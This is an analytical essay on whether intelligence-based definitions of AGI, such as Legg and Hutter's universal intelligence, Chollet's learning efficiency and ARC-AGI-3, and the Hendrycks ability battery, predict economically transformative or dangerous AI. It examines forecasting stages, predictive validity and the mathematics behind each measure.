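# Do Intelligence-Based Definitions of AGI Predict Transformative or Dangerous AI?

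## Intelligence measures and the outcomes forecasters care about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose mental abilities are about as broad as a person's. Researchers and companies have offered dozens of definitions. Some are based on a theory of intelligence and count a system as AGI once it scores well enough on a test of learning, reasoning or memory. Others are based on consequences. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the examples of AI that earns $100 billion in profits and AI that brings world economic growth to 10 percent a year.

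Most people who forecast AI or make policy about it care about consequences, such as when AI will transform the economy or when someone could use it to shut down a power grid. Intelligence scores are easier to get, because a tester can measure a model the week it appears, but they can substitute for these outcomes only if they predict them. Intelligence-based definitions of AGI leave open what would follow for the economy, or for danger, if a system reached the top of an intelligence scale.

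In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra. Musser gathered reactions for Scientific American in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first models that could handle language in general. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, found that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Both were comparing a machine with a human mind, but Goertzel's remark also bears on the economics, since doing the same work faster is worth money even if the model never becomes creative.

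### Three measures of intelligence

Musser uses two examples to show that breadth and level of ability vary independently. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while early language models did many things badly. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how to combine breadth and level, and three proposals do so in quite different ways.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define a measure meant to apply to any machine, whatever its senses or hardware. It is the reward a system can expect to earn across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

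*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at any known task with enough hand-coded knowledge or training data. A learning-efficiency measure instead assesses how little knowledge or data a system needs to master something new. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles. On the third version, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people could solve every environment, while the most advanced AI systems scored below 1 percent as of March 2026.

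*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on those psychologists give to people. It covers ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and long-term memory, each worth up to ten percentage points. A total of 100 percent represents a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

In this section, an intelligence score is a result on any of these measures, though they do not all measure the same thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one claim against several families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance and failed under the ability battery and Chollet's measure. Under economic definitions the result was undecided, for lack of evidence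 that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so a second judge might reach some different verdicts. But definitions that count different things can be expected to disagree, and more evidence about the systems will not by itself resolve the disagreement. A forecast of "a top intelligence score" therefore has little content until the forecaster names the measure.

### Transformative AI

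The term "transformative AI" was an attempt to avoid comparisons with the human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by the size of its impact because he was helping a philanthropic funder choose between causes. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

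Karnofsky admits that this definition leaves a great deal to judgement, and he gives a more detailed version that AI can meet in any one of several ways. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Finally, it would qualify if a technology built on it, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition directly.

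Neither version requires a human-like mind. Karnofsky writes that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, as long as it could bring about major changes in the world. One example is an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years relied on there being many routes to it, some of which would not need most of the functions of a human brain.

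Inferring transformative AI from general intelligence seems safer than inferring general intelligence from transformative AI. Karnofsky expected that a machine able to perform any intellectual task a person can would probably meet the condition about jobs. But that condition includes a price, and none of the three intelligence scores accounts for price. A system that got full marks on a battery of ability tests but cost a thousand dollars an hour to run would leave most jobs unchanged.

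Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted the term "transformative AI" for much the same reason. They argue that "human-level AI" and "AGI" are poorly defined and may miss what matters most for society, because AI could have extreme effects without human-level cognitive abilities. They also criticised how loosely people used "transformative". Consulting firms used it to describe AI's effects on finance, while others meant a break in the course of civilisation.

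Their remedy is a three-level scale. Every level involves change that no motivated group could in practice undo. Narrowly transformative AI would transform one domain, as nuclear weapons transformed warfare. Transformative AI would affect most areas of life, as electricity did, and raise productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI would radically change measures of human progress and well-being, and only this level matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

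Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radical level. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, later clarified in a note that it meant something extremely large, which may not be what other people mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". "Transformative AI by 2035" is therefore a much milder forecast in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense than in Karnofsky's.

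The two sources also differ over whether the change has to happen. Karnofsky's rough definition covers AI that precipitates the transition, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify a technology by its potential to do so. The condition about jobs in Karnofsky's detailed definition also concerns what systems can do. Under the definitions based on potential or capability, a model in a laboratory could already be transformative even if it had not affected economic statistics.

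Forecasters who need a numerical threshold for transformative AI usually base it on economic growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30 percent growth the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

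In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early figures are rough, but if they are roughly right, another tenfold increase would be about as large as the one between 1400 and the industrial era. Economists disagree widely about whether this will happen. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 percent to American output over a decade with forecasts of world growth above 30 percent a year.

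Converting the definition into a growth rate makes it easier to check but excludes changes that do not show up in economic output. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove might change the course of history without visibly affecting growth, and a forecaster who watched only gross world product would miss that change.

### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack or helping someone make a pathogen. A system can have such a capability even if nobody has used it to cause harm and the system is not broadly capable. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, gives the example of an AI that is not generally intelligent but hacks well enough that nobody can practically shut it down. METR lists biological weapons, cyber offence, persuasion and loss of human control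 among the severe risks of AGI, and adds that systems short of AGI could pose each of these risks to a lesser degree.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave these matters out of their AGI score. They separately define a "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and a "Cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and execute sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure. They write that either could arrive before or after AGI.

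A score of 100 percent represents one highly proficient, well-educated person, and explicitly not the pooled knowledge of all such people. Very few well-educated people could engineer a virus, so a system could get full marks without having that dangerous capability. A specialised system could also have the capability while doing poorly on most of the battery.

A full score on the battery might still be a warning, even if it did not measure danger directly. The battery tests long-term storage of new knowledge, so a system with full marks could presumably study virology, as some well-educated people do. Its danger might then depend on its training and motives. This argument applies only near the top of the scale. At 60 or 70 percent, with some abilities close to zero, the total alone is poor evidence for or against a pathogen risk.

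### From a capability to a changed society

Much of the confusion about dates comes from treating a long process as one event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, divides the process into three stages. First, some system gains a capability, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when companies and users have worked the capability into common products and routines. Society begins to transform when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states.

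AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast the transformation that results, as Sarma and colleagues observe. In their example, a computer scientist who predicted "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicted no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. If a developer showed a system in 2030 that could do all of an accountant's work, employment figures for accountants might not move until the 2040s. Accounting firms would first have to check that the system is reliable, rebuild their procedures around it and find out who is liable for its mistakes, and regulators would have to decide whether to accept its signature.

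The gap between the stages can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first American factories adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long, because software spreads through cloud services almost at once and capable AI might help with its own deployment. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. This is evidence of how fast people will try a new tool, which matters for deployment, but it is much weaker evidence about transformation, since the slow part of electrification was rebuilding factories around the motor.

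Separating the stages shrinks some disagreements that seem enormous. In one survey, the same population of AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. But separating the stages does not resolve every dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, using the same data and definitions, still reach very different conclusions.

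Economic transformation depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, which takes time and money and meets resistance. Severe harm doesn't require diffusion, because one group with access to a system, or with a stolen copy of it, may be enough to cause it. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base safety and security measures on capabilities as they develop, and labour and education policy on observed economic effects. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already require stronger protections when a model shows particular dangerous capabilities, whatever its general intelligence.

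An intelligence score belongs at most to the earliest stage. It is a laboratory result about an existing system, and Sarma and colleagues are unsure that controlled tests can establish the broad, real-world capabilities that cause the most concern. For such a result to lead to a tenfold rise in growth, the tested ability must be useful, the system must be affordable, and its use must spread widely. Fewer steps separate the result from a dangerous capability, but the test must have measured the relevant ability.

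### Predictive validity

Using a test score as a stand-in for another outcome is justified by the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict that outcome. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together thirty short tasks for children, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Legg and Hutter recount that the results predicted school performance well. The tasks themselves didn't guarantee this, so researchers could establish it only by comparing children's scores with how the same children did in class. Chollet adds that the outcome is always something people value, so a test is valid only for a particular purpose, such as predicting success at school.

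The method does not carry over easily to machines. Coin-counting is informative about a child because the faculties it uses also serve arithmetic and reading. Chollet gives chess as a counterexample. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need planning, learning and the rest of rational thought to play chess well, because human players use them. IBM's Deep Blue instead used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful for anything but similar board games. The same victory by a person would have been good evidence of wider ability. Chollet designed the learning-efficiency measure to rule out such shortcuts. It is reasonable to hope that a score for learning new things would predict performance on a wider range of tasks than a chess score does, but this remains an empirical question.

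No one has yet seen growth of 30 percent a year, so no one can check which intelligence scores precede it. Legg and Hutter describe a similar difficulty with animals, for which it is often unclear what an intelligence test should predict. If the standard were number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. For AI, the outcomes to predict are clear enough, but they have not happened yet. Researchers have to rely on smaller outcomes, such as the sales of a coding tool or the success of a simulated cyberattack, and on the few dozen systems that anyone has tested carefully.

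The ARC Prize Foundation nonetheless claims that its early tests had predictive power. For five years, language models grew enormously but barely improved on ARC-AGI-1. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored much higher, and over roughly the next year coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex found a large market. This sequence fits the claim, but it is a single episode that the test's makers interpreted after the fact. They also believe that later models had trained on many similar puzzles, which would raise scores without raising the ability the test is meant to measure.

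Hendrycks and colleagues state that their test battery does not directly predict automation or the economic spread of AI. They point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone generate billions of dollars without general intelligence. They also warn that a system could score 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

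A system can therefore score high and have little effect, or score low and have a large one. In the table below, a "high" score is a strong result for its date on a test of learning efficiency, and a "large" effect is one plainly visible in the software industry, which is still far short of transformative. An NVIDIA team's entry is the example of a high score with a small effect. It won the Foundation's 2025 contest with 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, using a small model and many synthetic puzzles. Deep Blue never took such a test, but it would score close to zero because it could not learn new skills. The most advanced models appear twice because their row depends on the version of the test.

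| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| High score | NVIDIA's entry to the 2025 ARC Prize, a small puzzle-solver that came first in the contest | Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which made steep gains on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as coding agents came into wide use |
| Low score | Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion and could do nothing else | The most advanced models of March 2026, which scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 while programmers relied on such models for everyday work |

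## What a universal intelligence score rewards

Legg and Hutter started from an idea common to many older definitions, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part of it mathematically. Because their measure is a formula, anyone can work out what a high score implies about a single environment, including the one people live and work in.

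### The formula

An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player wins both by correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good player would notice after some rounds and change the guess. Chess and paid work are also environments, with a win or a wage as the reward.

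The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Υ (upsilon) is the score.

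K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin flips would almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. The term 2^(−K) turns complexity into a weight. An environment with a K of 10 counts for 1/1,024 of its reward, and each further bit halves the weight again. Nobody can average equally over infinitely many environments, so some must count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones in the spirit of Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. (The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs, a well-known objection to the measure.)

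The formula therefore rewards behavior that does well on average, even if it sometimes fails. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth any intelligent player says "yes" without hesitation. But the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter accept this result because the intelligent player's behavior does better on average. Someone forecasting the effects of AI, however, cares about only one environment, so average performance across others is useful only as evidence about performance in that one.

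### What a high score guarantees

Imagine an agent that earned the most reward available in every environment, and let d be the gap between its score and the score of some real agent. That gap is the sum of the real agent's shortfalls, each multiplied by the weight of the environment where it occurs. No shortfall can be negative, because no agent can earn more than the most available. So no single weighted shortfall can be larger than the whole gap:

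2^(−K) × shortfall ≤ d, which means that shortfall ≤ d × 2^K

The score alone cannot support a tighter limit, since the entire gap might come from one environment.

For an environment with a K of 20, 2^K is about a million. An agent can lose at most 1 there, the whole reward, so the limit rules out complete failure only if d is below about one in a million. To ensure that the agent gets within 0.1 of the best result, d must be ten times smaller. At a K of 1,000, d must be below about 10^−301 to rule out even complete failure.

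A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, which is very little room to describe a recognisable workplace. Nobody can compute K for a hospital, but a program that reproduced its patients, staff, drugs and billing rules would surely be far longer than that. The laws of physics may fit into a short program, but the program would also have to pick out one hospital from everything those laws produce.

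No agent can get d low enough for the guarantee to reach that far. Suppose that in one environment pressing the left button on the first turn earns the full reward, and pressing the right button earns nothing, then or ever. A twin environment has the buttons reversed. An agent can't tell the two apart before it chooses, so it must lose the full reward in one of them, or half in each on average if it chooses at random. If both environments have a K of 20, every agent has a d of at least about one in a million, and no score can guarantee anything about environments with a K of 20 or more. The 20 is only an illustration, but some simplest pair of this kind exists, and the guarantee fails at that level of complexity and above.

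*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same device, a first move that leads irrevocably to "heaven" or "hell". AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest score, is as vulnerable to such a move as any other agent. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more credence to simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute K.

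An agent that was superb in one environment with a K of 1,000 would gain less than 10^−300 from it. If it was useless elsewhere, the rest of its score would come from environments that give reward regardless of what the agent does. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which they expect to score very low despite its skill at chess. They expect it to score below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The learner can exploit simple regularities in many environments, which Deep Blue cannot do.

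This seems right as a ranking of generality, but any specialist would score low for the same reason, however much its speciality matters. A system that could only run a semiconductor plant, or only break into the control systems of power stations, would score about as low as Deep Blue.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, raises the related objection that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at 100 or below. The first claim is certain, because there are only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits and infinitely many longer ones. The second is less obvious. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight but doubles the number of possible programs, so complex environments could still matter as a group even though each one counts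 for almost nothing.

Alexander instead counts each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and uses a mathematical device called an ultrafilter to pick a winner from the infinitely many votes. This approach does not use complexity, but its result depends on the choice of ultrafilter, and mathematicians have proved that no one can explicitly construct a useful one. The method therefore cannot give forecasters a ranking to use.

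### The Algorithmic IQ test

Legg and Veness estimate universal intelligence without computing K. They generate programs from random bits and treat each program as an environment. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of drawing it, so the sampling itself applies the weights, and an agent's estimated score is its average reward over the programs drawn. They call this estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

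Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random output. On each turn the program reads the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. The first bit of every program determines whether the sign of the rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so they discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn.

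They tested six agents. Most faced 10,000 sampled programs per test, while MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation, faced fewer. The table ranks the agents by score, with 100,000 turns in each environment.

| Rank | Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation to AIXI |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Learns the value of each action in each situation, and adjusts its own learning rate |
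| 3 | Q(λ) | Learns the same values, with a fixed learning rate |
| 4 | Q(0) | Uses a simpler version of Q(λ) |
| 5 | Freq | Prefers the action with the best average reward, and ignores its observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. With fewer turns, every learning agent scored lower, and the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, lost its lead. Their first attempts to make it score as well on short runs failed. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to help only up to a certain length. Changing the computing limit or the number of symbols the programs could use made little difference to the pattern.

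The measure can support a working test, and the test ranks simple learners in the order the testers already expected. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct, and they did not compare AIQ scores with anything the agents could do outside the test. Their results therefore provide no evidence that AIQ predicts performance elsewhere. The agents also had no knowledge of the human world, and it would not have helped them, because the environments were random snippets of code.

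The experiment bears on Alexander's objection. When Legg and Veness examined 200,000 usable programs, more than 60 percent were longer than ten symbols, and programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share. At a little over three bits per symbol, 20 symbols come to about 65 bits. Complex environments clearly matter more as a group than their individual weights suggest, although this doesn't settle what happens beyond Alexander's 100-bit threshold.

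Legg and Veness looked at a selection of the test's programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols were dull, while many with around 30 seemed incomprehensible. The complex environments in this test are mostly scrambled puzzles. Even if they accounted for most of the total score, an agent could master most of them without learning anything about a practical task such as running a hospital.

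### Would a near-perfect scorer learn any world?

A defender of the measure could accept all the arithmetic and still think a very high score would matter a great deal, because nobody could write down the right moves for infinitely many environments in advance. A machine near the top of the scale would have to be an extraordinary learner, so it could learn our world too, however little weight the formula gives it. Legg and Hutter take roughly this view. They call agents with very high universal intelligence "extremely powerful and general" and cite proofs that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so, including prediction problems, classification problems and certain environments in which no mistake is permanent.

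An agent can in principle get a near-perfect score without learning anything. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, and they prove that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the top score. The table stores AIXI's choices for a fixed number of early turns. After that the agent repeats a single action forever, but by then too little reward remains to affect the score much. Legg and Hutter had already answered a similar objection by saying that they do not care whether a machine works by clever methods or by an absurdly large table, as long as it works.

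This objection seems weak for real machines. If an environment could return only ten different signals, a table covering 80 turns would need about 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who built a near-perfect scorer would have to find a shorter method, and learning is the obvious candidate. But then the inference from score to power depends on what engineers could build, not on the formula.

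Exploration is a more serious problem. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it need not learn what other actions would have done. If early evidence suggests that an option is probably bad, AIXI may never try it and may miss a much better reward. Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not eventually reach the best possible performance in every computable environment. An agent can therefore have the maximum score and still never learn how some environments work.

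Other researchers have designed an agent that explores more and reaches the best performance on average over time. According to Leike and Hutter, this agent must take actions that it knows will very probably be extremely damaging or dangerous. It may also meet the mathematical standard by falling into a trap, because an agent that has ruined its prospects has little left to gain and can easily do as well as possible. The proofs about recoverable environments offer limited reassurance, since a manager of a hospital or a bank would not let a system learn by making mistakes that nobody can undo, and both have many of these.

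Existing systems avoid much of this exploration because they start with knowledge. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that some agents would beat AIXI on Earth because they already know a good deal about it. He would not advise anyone to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Prior knowledge of one complex environment adds almost nothing to the score, though it may be worth more to a taxi company than everything else the system can do.

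Hutter also proved that no other agent can beat AIXI in one environment without losing to it in another. But Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, including one that does nothing, because for any pattern of behaviour some environment rewards exactly that pattern and punishes the alternatives. Hutter's result therefore doesn't support the claim that a top scorer is powerful.

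The defence still has some force near the maximum score. A buildable machine that scored that high would probably be a formidable learner, and with enough safe practice it might well transform the economy or become dangerous. But a rise from the middle of the scale to somewhat above it could come entirely from better performance on tiny puzzles, in which case neither the guarantee nor the argument about learning would apply. A forecaster who waited for a near-perfect score would also miss any system that became transformative earlier through knowledge of our particular world.

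### Goertzel's pragmatic measure

If the trouble lies in the weights, an obvious remedy is to change them. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed this in a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. Ben Goertzel thought that people and practical AI systems combine some universality with a good deal of specialisation, and wanted a definition that fitted them better than Legg and Hutter's. His measure is an agent's expected success at goals in environments, with both drawn from distributions that the person using the measure chooses. In simplified notation:

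score = Σ w(μ, g) × V(π, μ, g), summed over environments μ and goals g

The weight w is how likely or important a goal in a given environment is, and V is how well the agent achieves that goal. Goertzel also defined a "degree of generality", so that a narrow system would not count as general merely because its speciality had a large weight. This lets evaluators report a system's performance and breadth as two numbers.

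The earlier derivation works here with w in place of 2^(−K), so the shortfall on any one goal is at most d/w. Suppose a forecaster gives software work a weight of 0.05, and a system falls 0.01 short of a perfect score. Its shortfall on software work is at most 0.2, a far better guarantee than the universal measure could offer for an environment that complicated. If the same forecaster gives pathogen design a weight of 0.0001, the limit for that goal is 100, which rules out nothing because the worst possible shortfall is 1. The system could have any level of skill at designing pathogens and still get this score. Raising the weight on biology would fix this but would weaken the guarantee for something else.

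Goertzel's measure therefore closes the gap for whatever the user has already decided is important. Legg and Veness had similarly suggested that the computer running the sampled programs could resemble the real world, so that an agent would meet each kind of challenge about as often as it occurs in reality. They chose a very simple machine because a realistic one would be much harder to build. To get the weights right, someone would need to know which tasks the world contains and how much each matters, which is a large part of what a forecaster of transformative AI is trying to find out.

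*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a mathematical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI in general. It argues that every notion of generality depends on a distribution of tasks, and that anyone who claims a system is AGI must also specify the tasks, how they are scored and the resources allowed. If someone restricts the tasks until a system can solve them all, Majumdar writes, the restriction "carries all the substantive content".

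Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the distribution can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. This is a problem mainly for definitions with a threshold. If AGI means success on at least 99 percent of tasks, a system that fails on exactly 1 percent qualifies, but it stops qualifying if the tasks it fails become slightly more common. An average like Goertzel's is more stable, because moving half a percent of the weight from one set of tasks to another can change it by at most half a percentage point. A forecaster using such a measure would do better to report the average than the date it crosses a threshold.

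Goertzel's second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides performance by the computing effort the agent used. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a later survey of his theory, still includes both versions. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

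Cost matters for economic questions, but dividing performance by cost is a poor way to account for it. Suppose one system achieves 0.9 of its goals with 100 units of computing and another achieves 0.09 with one unit. The weaker system's efficiency score is ten times higher, but an employer would want to know whether the stronger one can do the job for less than a worker's wage. Dividing by cost is even less helpful for assessing dangerous capabilities, since a group that wanted a pathogen might need the expensive system to succeed only once.

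The most natural score for predicting economic transformation would weight each task by its share of the world's wages and include a condition on cost. It would track the economy much better than Legg and Hutter's score does. But it would be very close to the jobs condition in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which a forecaster could state directly without a theory of intelligence.

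## What a learning-efficiency score rewards

Like Goertzel, Chollet thinks a measure of general ability has to specify its tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people. It also proposes measuring how much information an agent needed before it could earn its reward, rather than adding up the reward as Legg and Hutter do.

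### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen set of tasks, called a scope. For each task, the system trains on example situations with feedback and produces a fixed procedure called a skill program. The tester then measures how well that program handles new situations. A neural network that can play one video game is a skill program, and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced it. If an engineer studies an IQ test and writes a program that passes it, the intelligence is the engineer's, not the program's.

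In simplified form, each task adds this much to the score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average over the scope. Value is how much the person using the measure cares about the task, and skill is the performance level that person accepts as good enough. For the other terms, Chollet uses the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do. The shortest program that does the task well enough counts as length 1.

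- Priors are the share of that program that the system already contains when training starts.
- Experience is the share that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after someone combines the starting system with the shortest program that gets every training example right.

A task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does it, if the behaviour that worked in training also works in the test.

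Nobody can compute these lengths, but invented numbers can show which systems score higher. Suppose two systems learn to prepare tax returns to the same standard. One starts with 10 percent of the solution, gets 30 percent from practice and works out the remaining 60 percent, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The other, which its developer trained beforehand on millions of old returns, starts with 90 percent, gets 5 percent from practice and works out 5 percent, for a ratio of about 0.05. The first scores nearly thirty times higher, although an accounting firm would have no reason to prefer either.

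This is what Chollet means when he says that developers can "buy" skill. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in storage. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game with almost no ability to generalise. This is expensive because the examples have to cover the task densely. In 2019 Chollet cited a driving system for which 30 million training situations were not enough. For forecasting economic effects, the price of data and computing power matters more than the learning-efficiency score, because a lab that can afford enough of both can sell the skill.

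Chollet accepts this. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a blog, he called language models a curve fitted to a very large dataset, and said such a curve could be "tremendously useful" for automating a known task that resembles the training data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* applies the same distinction to AGI, calling a system that can automate most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". *ARC-AGI-3* adds that present reasoning models can automate any field that the underlying model knows well and where there is an exact way to check answers. It expects companies to extend automation to new fields wherever the investment pays.

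A low score is therefore no evidence that automation is far off. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a machine that solved his puzzles as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, which would make it valuable. He called this idea highly speculative and listed unproven validity among the test's weaknesses. He also left computation, time, energy and risk out of his main formula, although he thought a later version might include them. Any of these could stop employers from using an efficient learner.

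One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a scholarly reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object much, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and does not insist that it is the only correct one.

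### How ARC-AGI-3 turns learning into a number

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the uncomputable formula with a score that testers can calculate. It consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most a few keys, an undo button and a click, and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes the first time it encounters each level. Only actions that affect the game count, so private reasoning does not change the score.

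ARC Prize tries to equalise priors by designing games that contain no words, numbers or familiar objects and avoid resembling existing games. It does not measure what a model has already learned, which is a large departure from the 2019 formula, where priors are in the denominator. This approach does not address a complaint that Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, made to Musser. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, whereas current models have been trained on much of the internet.

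For each level that a system finishes, the rule is

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. Squaring makes inefficiency expensive. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, where a plain ratio would give 50, and ARC Prize chose the square to separate near-human play from much worse play. A system that beats the baseline can earn at most 115 percent on a level. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, but the text and the current documentation both give 115.)

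Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a system finishes in 100. Its efficiency is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1 percent for completing the level. In official runs, however, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4 percent. This system's run would end after 50 actions with a score of zero.

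The levels of a game also have different weights. In a game of five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. Without the cut-off, a system that finished the game using ten times the baseline number of actions would score 1 percent. One that matched the baseline on the easy first level and then got stuck would score 6.7 percent. This ranking is defensible as a measure of learning, since slow completion may be little more than trial and error. But an office that wanted a form filled in would prefer the slow system, because extra clicks do almost no harm. The ranking makes more sense for work in which each mistake does damage, such as adjusting a patient's medication.

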